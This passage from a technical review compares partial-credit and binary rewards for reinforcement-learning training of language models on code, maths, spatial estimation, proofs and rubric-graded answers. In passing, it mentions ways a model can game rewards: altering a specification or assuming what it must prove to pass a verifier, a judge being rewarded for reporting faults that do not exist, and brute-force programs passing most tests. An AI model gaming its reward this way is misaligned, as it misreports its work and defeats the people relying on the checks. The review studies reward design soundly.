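group mean = w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + w_Kρ_K

When there are many easy tests, they account for most of this average. Wang and colleagues argue that a program then rises above the average mainly by passing more easy tests than other programs, and that progress on a few hard tests makes little difference. They call this cardinality bias.

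The bias comes from easy tests that a few programs fail, rather than directly from the size of the average. A test that every program passes raises all scores equally, so it leaves the advantages unchanged. If tests have equal weight and programs pass or fail them independently, a test with pass rate ρ adds ρ(1 − ρ) to the variance of the total score. That is 0.0475 for ρ = 0.95 and 0.16 for ρ = 0.20, so 100 easy tests together add about three times as much variance as 10 hard ones, even though each easy test adds less.

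Wang and colleagues use the same numbers in an example. A problem has 100 easy tests with ρ = 0.95 and 10 hard ones with ρ = 0.20. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Scoring rule | Weight of an easy test | Weight of a hard test | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 1/110 | 1/110 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty weights | 0.150 | 0.670 | 13.5 | 10.85 |
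| Difficulty weights, corrected for number of tests | 0.0015 | 0.067 | 0.135 | 0.41 |

The scale of the scores differs from row to row, so only the ranking within a row matters. Giving hard tests over four times the weight is not enough to put B ahead, because there are ten times as many easy tests. The last row uses the formula from VeRPO, Wang and colleagues' training method:

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / (Nⱼ + δ)

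Nⱼ = sum over all tests i of exp(−(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)² / 2σ²)

The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, and α (set to 2) controls how much more. Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests similar in difficulty to test j. The width σ determines what counts as similar, and δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. In the example, Nⱼ is about 100 for each easy test and 10 for each hard one. After the division, the easy tests are worth 0.15 in total and the hard ones 0.67.

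The same correction can change the sign of an advantage. In a second example, there are 100 easy tests and one hard test, which only a fifth of the programs pass. One program passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones. With difficulty weights alone, it scores 14.17 against a group mean of 14.38, so the update makes it less likely even though it passes the hard test. With the full formula, it scores 0.81 against a mean of 0.28, so the update makes it more likely.

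Still, the formula measures how rarely programs pass a test, not how close a program is to being correct. Program B fails half of the easy tests, and it may have passed its five hard ones because of a better algorithm or a lucky guess. VeRPO adds a separate binary reward for passing the whole test suite, which keeps full correctness part of the goal.

### What the reweighted score added

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of VeRPO on Qwen3-8B in a setting with several turns. The model could make up to four attempts at a problem and saw the results of running its program after each one. These are the pass@1 results on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site:

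| Training reward | pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.61 |
| Raw pass rate | 29.41 |
| Difficulty weights only | 35.23 |
| Calibrated score (the full formula) | 37.62 |
| VeRPO's binary part only | 34.68 |
| Raw pass rate plus VeRPO's binary part | 35.75 |
| Calibrated score plus VeRPO's binary part | 40.44 |

The raw pass rate alone was again no better than a binary reward. It did 2.2 points worse on Codeforces, and on four other benchmark scores it was slightly higher on two and lower on two. Wang and colleagues write that difficulty weights without the correction also did worse than the binary reward, but in their results those weights did 3.6 points better on Codeforces and worse on three of the other four scores. The calibrated score beat the binary reward on all five scores.

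Partial credit accounts for only some of the 8.83-point difference between VeRPO and standard GRPO. VeRPO's binary reward also differs from the standard one, because it gives less for a solution that takes more attempts. Training with the binary reward alone reached 34.68%. Adding the calibrated score raised this by 5.8 points, while adding the raw pass rate instead raised it by only 1.1.

With several attempts, the rewards also differ in timing. VeRPO scores each attempt, so partial credit can arrive up to four times, while the binary reward depends on the final result. With a single attempt, both rewards arrive once, at the end, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of a finer-grained reward. In that setting, VeRPO's average gain over binary GRPO was 1.26 points across six benchmarks, compared with 3.12 points with several attempts.

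### Problems with no successes at the start

The models in these experiments could already solve many of their training problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) stud ​ied problems that a model never solved, even with many attempts. It introduced DELTA, a benchmark of synthetic programming problems grouped into families that require similar skills. One set of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for it, so the model could not have seen solutions in that language.

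In the HAS problem family, a program must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of these problems in 128 samples. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 742 of them, using 16 programs per problem, and compared three schedules.

With the binary reward, training stalled because there were no successes to reinforce. With the pass-rate reward, scores rose and then levelled off after about 100 steps, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. The third schedule used the pass rate as a warm-up, then switched to the binary reward. The share of programs passing every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved nearly every problem.

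The warm-up did not have to teach the model to solve the problems reliably. Each training step sampled 768 programs across 48 problems, so a success rate of 0.01% would produce about one full pass every 13 steps. With a binary reward, GRPO strongly reinforces a lone full pass and nothing else in its group, whereas with a pass-rate reward it can also reinforce failed programs that pass most of the tests. This may be why training had to switch to the binary reward before the rare successes could become common.

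### Why the same schedule helped in one study and not in another

Li and colleagues' two-stage run followed nearly the same plan as Sun and colleagues' successful one but brought no gain. The obvious explanation is that a warm-up helps only when the model can't pass all of a problem's tests at first. Li and colleagues' binary run solved 2,702 of its 3,521 training problems, so it had many successes to learn from without a warm-up.

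This explanation fits the two main results but is incomplete. Sun and colleagues also tried a 100-step warm-up on REGEX, a family of pattern-matching puzzles that the model had a small chance of solving from the start. The model improved faster and more steadily than with the binary reward alone. A warm-up can therefore help when successes are rare, not only when they are absent.

A warm-up does not always help a model that cannot yet pass every test. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the pass rate rose modestly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a full pass. Li and colleagues' training set also contained hundreds of problems that their model did not solve under either reward. If partial credit generally made such problems solvable, the pass-rate run should have solved many that the binary run missed. It solved 45, fewer than the 52 that only the binary run solved.

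How closely the problems are related may also matter. All the HAS puzzles ask for the same kind of pattern detection, so what the model learns from solving one can help it solve hundreds of others. A hard contest problem may need an algorithm that few other problems in the set require. Li and colleagues' runs visited each problem only about 14 times on average, which leaves little chance to find and reinforce a rare solution. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that easier problems crowd out the hardest ones in large mixed training sets.

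Another of their experiments supports this view. They trained the model first on simple puzzles, then on REGEX and finally on HAS, and it again learned to solve nearly all the HAS problems. When they replaced REGEX with an equally difficult family of problems about comparing numbers, the model's success rate stayed low. Practice on another skill could replace the warm-up only if that skill was related.

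These results suggest that a pass-rate warm-up helps only if full passes are rare, partial passes lead towards the method the model lacks, and the first successes carry over to other problems. The two studies don't prove this, since they also differ in their models, problems and training lengths. A direct test would use one model and one kind of problem and vary only how often the model succeeds at the start.

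### Rewards that keep a full pass far ahead

Two studies from later in 2026 kept partial credit throughout training but made it worth much less than full success. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO and this reward:

- 1.1 for a program that passes every test
- one tenth of the pass rate for a program that passes some
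- −0.1 for a program that passes none

This reward acts almost like a binary one when a group contains a full pass. For the earlier group of four programs that pass 10, 8, 5 and 1 of ten tests, the GRPO advantages are +1.73, −0.50, −0.57 and −0.66, close to those under a binary reward. When no program in the group passes every test, GRPO's scaling cancels the factor of one tenth, and the advantages are the same as under a plain pass-rate reward.

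Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding the share of tests passed gave small gains over a binary reward. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 65.41 to 66.30 with the original tests, and from 67.84 to 68.39 with a more varied set. Without the program that filters invalid tests from the varied set, the score rose from 66.02 to 67.21.

Groups without successes can explain only part of this. Zhang and colleagues selected problems that the model solved in 20% to 90% of trials. Even at a 20% success rate, only about 17% of groups of eight programs would contain no successes.

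Another explanation they offer is that many of the tests were wrong. When they inspected tests that had passed the filter, about 10% were still invalid. A correct program that fails an invalid test gets the same binary reward as a useless one, but with partial credit it can still rank at the top of a group in which no program passes every test. The largest gain came in the run without the filter, as expected if this explanation is right, although differences of about one point could also be due to chance.

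*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain with a score that resembles a pass rate. It replaces the tests with a program verifier, software that tries to prove a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. The verifier breaks the proof into obligations, such as showing that the program never reads past the end of an array. The model earns up to 1 point for the weighted share of obligations it satisfies, plus 2 points for a complete proof. It loses points if it changes the specification or assumes what it was supposed to prove.

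On DafnyBench, a collection of programs with formal specifications, the model had to write both the code and its proof. It succeeded on 93.5% of held-out problems after training with this reward, compared with 71.0% after training with a binary reward under otherwise identical settings. Before training, its success rate was 66.1%. The advantage over the binary reward was smaller when the code was provided and the model only had to write the proof.

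Since the untrained model already solved two thirds of the problems, groups in which every attempt fails would come mainly from the remaining third. The kind of partial score may also matter. The share of proof obligations satisfied may be a better guide to how close a program is to being correct than the share of tests passed, because each obligation covers every input, while a brute-force program can pass most tests by handling small inputs. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the 2-point bonus.

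### Small models and contest problems

None of these later studies repeats Li and colleagues' comparison between a raw pass rate and a binary reward. The evidence comparing the two still comes mostly from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and from short, self-contained programming problems. Li and colleagues used the same training settings for every reward, which isolates the effect of the reward, but a pass-rate run might do better with settings chosen for it.

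Chance is a particular concern for the warm-up result. Sun and colleagues' published settings list only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. When success depends on a few rare programs appearing during hundreds of flat steps, another seed could make the jump come much earlier or later, or perhaps not at all. However, the researchers also saw a long flat stretch followed by a jump with a larger model, Nemotron-14B, on the same puzzles.

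Partial credit has also been used in training at a much larger scale. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 longer software tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks the model's work passed, but it dropped to zero if the work broke any existing behaviour that the tests covered. The model improved on all six benchmarks, including a rise from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software. They compared the trained model only with the original, not with one trained on a binary reward, so the improvement can't be attributed to partial credit.

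The failures in this setting look different from the brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests. On DeepSWE, the original model's failed attempts passed a median of 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one, the model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, which caused 16 of 137 tests to fail. If such near misses are typical of longer software tasks, a pass rate could be a better guide there than on contest problems. A matched run with a binary reward would test this.

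## Experiments on closeness to a correct answer and on graded marks

Besides test pass rates, partial-credit rewards can be based on an answer's distance from the correct one, its overlap with the correct one, or a judge's mark. Few experiments compare these rewards directly with binary ones. When only the reward changed, partial credit led to slightly lower accuracy than a binary reward in one study of spatial estimation and much lower accuracy in one of school maths. Most of the methods with reported gains also changed other parts of training.

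### When a near miss means a nearly right method

Rewarding closeness to the correct answer is useful if better methods produce closer answers. This is usually true of estimation tasks. A model that judges the length and width of a room more accurately will usually estimate its floor area better, although errors in the two measurements can cancel out. The same holds for reading a value off a chart or drawing a box around an object in a photograph.

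In exact mathematics, a closer answer often doesn't reflect better reasoning. Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens and 4 pens are broken, so 92 work. A model that ignores the broken pens answers 96, which is 4% off. Another model plans the solution correctly but writes 12 × 8 = 69, and so answers 65, which is 29% off. A reward based on closeness scores the first model higher, although it misunderstood the problem and the second only made an arithmetic slip.

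Verma (2026) ranks graded rewards by this kind of risk in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an engineer's account of training runs on one or a few GPUs. Overlap between the predicted and correct image regions is the safest, because a model can hardly raise it without locating the object better. Numerical closeness in maths is riskier, because a wrong process can give an answer close to the right number.

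### A small closeness term in school maths

Jha and Kumar use closeness to score answers to maths problems. When the correct answer is at least 1, their score is 1 / (1 + relative error). If the correct answer is 100, a reply of 90 has a closeness of 0.91 and a reply of 0 has a closeness of 0.5, which is high for an answer that may reflect no work.

The weights limit the damage, because a wrong answer earns only 0.10 times its closeness. An answer of 90 earns 0.091 and an answer of 0 earns 0.05. A correct answer earns 0.30 plus up to 0.15 more, depending on how many of the four answers in its group agree on the most common result, for a total between 0.34 and 0.45. However, this part of the method does not subtract a group average, so it makes every answer with a positive reward more likely, including the answer of 0.

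During the first 100 training steps, about 49% of answers were correct, and the closeness term raised the share of rewarded answers to about 55%. (The abstract gives the starting figure as 38%.) The 55% includes wrong answers only if their closeness was above 0.1, which was true of about 12% of them. That is oddly few, since any reply between −800 and 1,000 passes this threshold when the correct answer is 100. Most of the wrong answers must have been very far off or contained no readable number. Training cut answers off at 192 tokens, which may explain some of the missing numbers.

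The setting is distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher's predictions. A student of 0.5 billion parameters trained with the full method solved 69.8% of problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Removing the closeness term lowered this to 66.3%, the largest drop from removing any single component. These are averages over five runs with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

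It is less clear how much of the 3.5 points would carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning. The losses from removing each of nine components separately add up to 18.5 points, but removing all nine together lowers the score by only 6.7, so the components evidently depend on each other. Jha and Kumar also did not test adding closeness alone to their simpler baseline, which used a binary reward and scored 65.4%.

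### Estimating distances, sizes and directions

Spatial questions should suit closeness rewards better. Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 50,000 questions about things such as the depth, distance and size of objects. Their reward for a numerical answer is

reward = 2 / (1 + exp(k × error²))

An exact answer earns 1, and a larger k makes the reward stricter. If the answer is in metres, an error of about 1.05 metres earns half the reward when k = 1, and an error of about 0.1 metres earns half when k = 100. As k grows further, the reward approaches a binary one. Unlike Jha and Kumar's formula, this one uses the absolute error, so its strictness depends on the unit of measurement.

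Some questions have no numerical answer, so Jiao and colleagues define other kinds of near miss. When the model must choose among four or eight directions, it gets half credit for a direction adjacent to the correct one and none for anything further away. A count that is off by one gets 0.37. The training code converts these marks into errors and applies the same formula to them, so the final reward depends on k. No experiment tests the half credit separately.

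The main comparison uses VSI-Bench, a set of questions about indoor videos. The last column gives the number of steps a run needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy.

| Reward | Algorithm | Average accuracy (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | GRPO | 54.4 | 310 |
| Smooth, k fixed | GRPO | 53.8 | 390 |
| Smooth, k fixed | Modified GRPO | 55.4 | 250 |
| Smooth, k rising steadily | Modified GRPO | 58.9 | 150 |
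| Smooth, k rising along an S-shaped curve | Modified GRPO | 60.0 | 130 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, and the smooth reward was slower and 0.6 points worse. The gap is small enough to be chance, but if anything VSI-Bench should have favoured the smooth reward, because the benchmark also gives partial credit for numerical answers. For example, an estimate of 15.9 square metres for a room of 14.7 scores 0.9.

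Jiao and colleagues argue that GRPO obscures fine differences between rewards when it rescales them within a group. Their modified version multiplies each advantage by the answer's own smooth reward. Suppose four answers are all far off and earn 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Standard GRPO gives the best of them an advantage of +1.73, and the modified version reduces this to about 0.03. Trivial differences between bad answers no longer cause large updates, but the method also loses most of the signal from groups without a good answer, where partial credit was supposed to help.

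No run combines the modified algorithm with a binary reward. Such a run would multiply the advantages of wrong answers by 0 and those of correct answers by 1, so the model would learn only from correct answers. Without this run, it is unclear how much of the gain depends on a smooth reward.

Most of the improvement came from making the reward stricter during training. Accuracy also depended on the final value of k, reaching 54.8% with 25, 60.0% with 100 and 57.9% with 400. Sun and colleagues used a similar schedule for code, training first on pass rates and then on a binary reward. In both cases, lenient scoring worked early in training but not as the final objective.

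The full method's lead over GRPO with a binary reward was larger with less data. The lead was 9 points with 20,000 questions (57.6% against 48.6%) and 5.6 points with 50,000.

### A chart-reading reward that grades only correct answers

Reading a value from a chart without printed numbers is also estimation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, use a much stricter reward for it:

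reward = (1 − relative error / 0.02)² if the relative error is below 2%, and 0 otherwise

The table compares the two closeness formulas for a correct answer of 100.

| Reply | Jha and Kumar, closeness | Jha and Kumar, weighted reward | Chart-reading reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.34 to 0.45 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0 |

Under the formula, the reward falls most steeply for small errors, although Zhang and colleagues describe the slope there as gentle. The first half per cent of error removes 0.44 of the reward, and the last half per cent removes 0.06.

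The benchmark counts an answer as correct if it is within 2% of the true value, the same tolerance as the reward, so any answer that earns partial reward is also correct on the benchmark. An answer that is 3% off earns no more than a random guess. If every answer in a group fails, the reward therefore can't separate the better ones from the worse. It only ranks correct answers by precision, so if most answers in a group are nearly exact, one that is 1% off gets a negative advantage even though it counts as correct.

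Zhang and colleagues partly avoided all-failing groups by choosing 3,400 training questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. In models already trained on worked examples, training with this reward raised accuracy from 50.2% to 60.1% at 3 billion parameters and from 61.9% to 66.0% at 7 billion. The experiments varied the stages of training but not the reward, so a binary reward with the same 2% tolerance might have worked as well.

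### Overlap between regions, sets and texts

The standard overlap score for image regions is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. *Ortho2CAD* applies the same measure to volumes. If the correct box is 10 units square and the model draws a box of the same size 2 units too far to the right, the boxes share an area of 80 and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. At 5 units it is 0.33. At 10 units or more it is 0, so IoU gives no guidance to a model whose boxes all miss the object.

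Verma used IoU as the reward on RefCOCO, a task in which the model draws a box around the object that a phrase describes. The average reward rose from 0.321 to 0.881 by step 44, then fell to 0.790 by step 84. There was no matching run with a binary reward, and these figures are training rewards, not results from an independent test.

Other logs in the same book show when a binary reward is enough. On CLEVR, where the model counts objects in a picture, Verma rewarded only the exact count, and accuracy rose from about 78% to 100% in roughly 127 steps. Closeness would have been easy to define for counting, but the model was already right about three times out of four, which was often enough for it to learn from a binary reward. On hard competition maths, by contrast, a 32-billion-parameter model with a binary reward learned nothing in about 70% of its steps, because every answer in those steps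 was wrong.

For sets and texts, the usual overlap score is F1:

F1 = 2 × number of shared items / (items in the answer + items in the reference)

If a question asks for Jupiter's four largest moons and the model names three of them plus Titan, its answer shares three items with the correct list and scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Each shared item is a correct piece of the answer, but the words in a text often can't be judged separately like this. If the correct date is 7 June 1954, the reply "7 June 1955" scores 0.67 and the reply "1954" scores 0.5, so a false date scores higher than a true but incomplete one.

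Verma replaced a binary reward with F1 for a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search tool. Training became steadier, but the model improved more at guessing than at searching. Verma made two other fixes to the algorithm at the same time, so the effect of F1 is hard to isolate. A later run with F1 as its only reward collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600.

The book also describes a run in which the training score stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. One chapter attributes this to the F1 reward, but the detailed account shows that F1 was one of five parts of the reward. These logs come mostly from single runs, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

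In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison of two rewards on longer texts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths questions whose reference answers often include explanations and average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level. One reward was a binary check of whether the reference answer appeared in the reply. The other was Jaccard similarity, which applies IoU to words by dividing the number of words the two texts share by the number of different words across both.

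Training with the binary reward raised accuracy from 43.4% to 57.2%, while training with Jaccard similarity, a measure of word overlap, lowered it from 43.4% to 41.7%. The binary check must have missed many correct answers that were worded differently from the reference, but the answers it rewarded were probably right. Jaccard similarity rewarded nearly every reply, mostly for sharing words with the reference.

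Text similarity can also score code. SWE-RL, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2025, rewards the model according to how similar its patch (its proposed change to a program) is to the one that human developers wrote. This graded reward did better than a reward given only for reproducing the developers' patch exactly. But hardly any patches match exactly, so the result does not show how similarity would compare with a binary reward for passing all the tests.

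A patch can look similar to the correct one without being close to correct. If the correct line is "if i <= n:" and the model writes "if i < n:", nine characters match and the character-level F1 score is 0.95, but the missing character may be the bug. A correct patch that solves the problem in another way could score far lower.

### A judge's confidence as a score

Su and colleagues mainly propose a reward based on a judge, which reads the reply's last line and the reference answer and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The binary version uses this verdict as the reward. The soft version uses the probability the judge assigns to its verdict if the verdict is 1, and one minus that probability if it is 0. For example, if the judge outputs 0 with probability 0.9, the reward is 0.1.

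This number measures the judge's confidence, not how much of the answer is right. A half-correct answer and a fully correct one in unfamiliar notation may both get 0.5. Combining such scores with GRPO's scaling would be risky, because a wrong answer could receive a large advantage just because the judge was slightly less confident in rejecting it than in rejecting the others.

Su and colleagues report that soft rewards from a judge scaled better than binary rewards from fixed rules, especially for free-form answers. The comparison changes both the grader and the type of reward, and a judge can recognise a correct answer in different words even when its score is binary. The quality of the judge also matters, as the model reached 62.7% on the maths questions with a 72-billion-parameter judge and 58.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

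### Marks for written proofs

A proof has no final number to measure closeness to. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, have a judge give each proof one of three marks:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The judge awards 0.5 only if the method is sound, so an answer that earns partial credit here is nearly right by definition. A reward based on numerical closeness uses only the final value, which is indirect evidence that the method was sound. When the task is to write a proof, the answer consists of the reasoning, so an outcome reward can grade the reasoning directly.

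Shao and colleagues trained the judge to apply the scale using a sample of proofs marked by mathematicians. Its closeness reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the expert's. The judge could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right mark even if it reported faults that did not exist, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real and multiplied the judge's reward by that model's score. The average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of its marks.

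The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward, if it follows the required format, is

reward = 0.76 × proof mark + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned mark × quality of the self-analysis

| Judge's mark | Model's own mark | Reward if the self-analysis is otherwise faultless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

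A proof that gets 0 can thus earn almost a quarter of the reward if the model also grades it 0. Even when every proof in a group gets 0, the rewards can differ, and the update then favours accurate self-assessment.

The trained model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, with a large search over candidate proofs. The experiments compare it with other models and test how much repeated revision helps. They do not include a version trained on binary marks, so it is unknown how much the 0.5 mark contributed.

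A grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a scale from 0 to 7 but asks the judge only whether a proof is correct (6 or 7) or incorrect (0 to 5). If that verdict were used as a reward, a proof worth 5 points would receive the same reward as a blank page. The judge would also not have to distinguish a minor error from a critical gap, as the 0.5 mark requires.

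## Experiments on rubric scores as the training reward

Most experiments on rubric rewards compare them with other graded scores, such as a judge's overall rating, and few compare them with a binary reward. Rubrics usually did better, mainly because they tell the judge what to look for. Having more possible scores seems to matter much less.

### From a medical question to a single number

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, his total bicarbonate deficit is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because rapid overcorrection is risky.

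GPT-4o wrote seven criteria based on the question and the reference answer. The table applies the weights used in training to two invented responses. Response A calculates the deficit and recommends the full 780 mEq. Response B recommends about 150 mEq and explains why a partial dose is safer, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula (essential) | 1.0 | met | not met |
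| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (essential) | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial (important) | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the adjusted dose (important) | 0.7 | not met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values (important) | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Interprets the base deficit (optional) | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection (pitfall avoided) | 0.9 | not met | met |
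| Total | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Response A scores 2.0 / 5.3, or 0.38, and Response B scores 2.6 / 5.3, or 0.49. If the judge passed A on the fourth criterion for its arithmetic alone, A would score 0.51 and rank above B, even though A recommends five times the reference dose.

### A rating with and without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues made rubrics like this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 responses per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One version of the reward was the weighted sum. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. In the main baseline, the judge gave the same kind of rating without seeing a rubric.

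The rubric-guided rating worked best overall. Compared with the rating without a rubric, it led to relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

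A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge saw when rating a response from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The response only | 23.9 |
| The response and a reference answer | 31.7 |
| The response and a rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| The response and a rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9 |
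| The response and a rubric written by people | 34.8 |

All five rewards have ten levels, so the number of levels can't explain the differences. Some of the 12-point gain comes from the reference answer, which contains medical knowledge that the judge may lack, but a rubric written without the reference answer still added 8 points. In a similar run, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses, and the score was 32.7%, so the benefit doesn't depend on a stronger model writing the rubric. Settling the criteria in advance may make the judge apply the same standard to every response in a group.

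HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, so it may favour models trained to satisfy rubrics. The gain varied with the judge. When Gunjal and colleagues compared judges on medical questions, the rubric raised the score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter judge but by only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter one.

In their tests of rubric design, having more criteria helped, but more elaborate weights did not. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the importance labels instead raised it to 38.8%.

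### Checklists compared with learned reward models

When answers can't be checked, developers often train a reward model on human preferences and use its score as the reward. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with checklists written for each instruction.

A language model wrote each checklist by comparing several responses of varying quality and listing the ways a response could fail. It also gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then scored each response 25 times on each item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce noise. For items that code can check exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the judge's score with a program's result. The final score was the weighted average over all items.

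They used this score to choose the better of two sampled responses to each instruction, not directly as a reward. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item and trained on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. DPO uses only which response won, so the size of the difference mattered only for selecting pairs. The study therefore tests whether checklists rank responses well, not whether partial credit works as a reward in GRPO.

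The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the FollowBench column shows the percentage of cases in which the model met every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness.

| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
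| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The title overstates the result. Checklists were the only reward source that improved every benchmark, but the Skywork model did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Checklists had their clearest advantage on FollowBench, where the constraints resemble checklist items.

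The comparison with the same judge is more informative about partial credit. Both versions averaged 25 scores from 0 to 100, but the checklist version did 5 points better on FollowBench. Without the checking programs, it was still 3.5 points ahead. As in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the criteria helped when the scale stayed the same.

The specialised reward models were better at predicting which response people would prefer. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, a test of this ability, Skywork's accuracy was 89.9% and the checklist score's was 80.7%. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the most accurate reward is not always the best one to train on.

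### Rubrics from scientific documents

Bhattarai and colleagues tested whether the benefits of rubric training carry over to other tasks. A language model turned scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The judge saw the source passage, but the model being trained had to answer without it.

After GRPO training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct earned 71.7% of the available rubric points on held-out questions, up from 26.1%. When trained instead on worked answers from the same documents, it earned 41.8%. The same judge scored the answers in training and on the held-out questions, so some of the gain could reflect that judge's scoring biases.

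The model also improved on tests with checkable answers that had no connection to the documents:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH, competition maths | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Main, graduate-level science | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, a harder subset | 24.2 | 32.3 |

The GPQA gains are the largest, as expected from training on scientific questions. But the original model scored about 25% on these tests, which is what random guessing gives with four options, so part of the gain might come from handling the options or the answer format more carefully. Bhattarai and colleagues report one training run and no run with a binary reward, so their results don't show that partial credit caused the transfer.

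### What a weighted sum discards

Bhattarai and colleagues argue that rubrics help because they offer many reward levels. Seven criteria give 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of verdicts, or 3⁷ = 2,187 if the judge can also give half credit, but many of these patterns add up to the same score.

The bicarbonate rubric has 128 patterns but only 34 different totals. For example, a response that meets only the criterion on the recommended dose earns 1.0 point. So does a response that uses the patient's values and interprets the base deficit but never recommends a dose.

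The number of useful levels is smaller still, because many criteria don't distinguish the responses in a group. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, received the same verdict for every response in a group. Such a criterion has no effect on the advantages, just like a test that every program passes. If five of the seven criteria don't distinguish the responses, the other two allow at most four different scores.

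Fixed weights also lose much of their effect in such a group. If the responses differ only on the optional criterion about the base deficit, GRPO's scaling makes the advantages as large as if the responses had differed only on the recommended dose, even though the optional criterion has a low weight.

Researchers have proposed several ways to change the sum:

- *Adjusting the judge's scale.* A judge that gives graded scores may separate good and bad responses by 0.7 on one criterion and by 0.1 on another, so the first counts seven times as much at equal weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) applies a clipping function to each score before adding them up.
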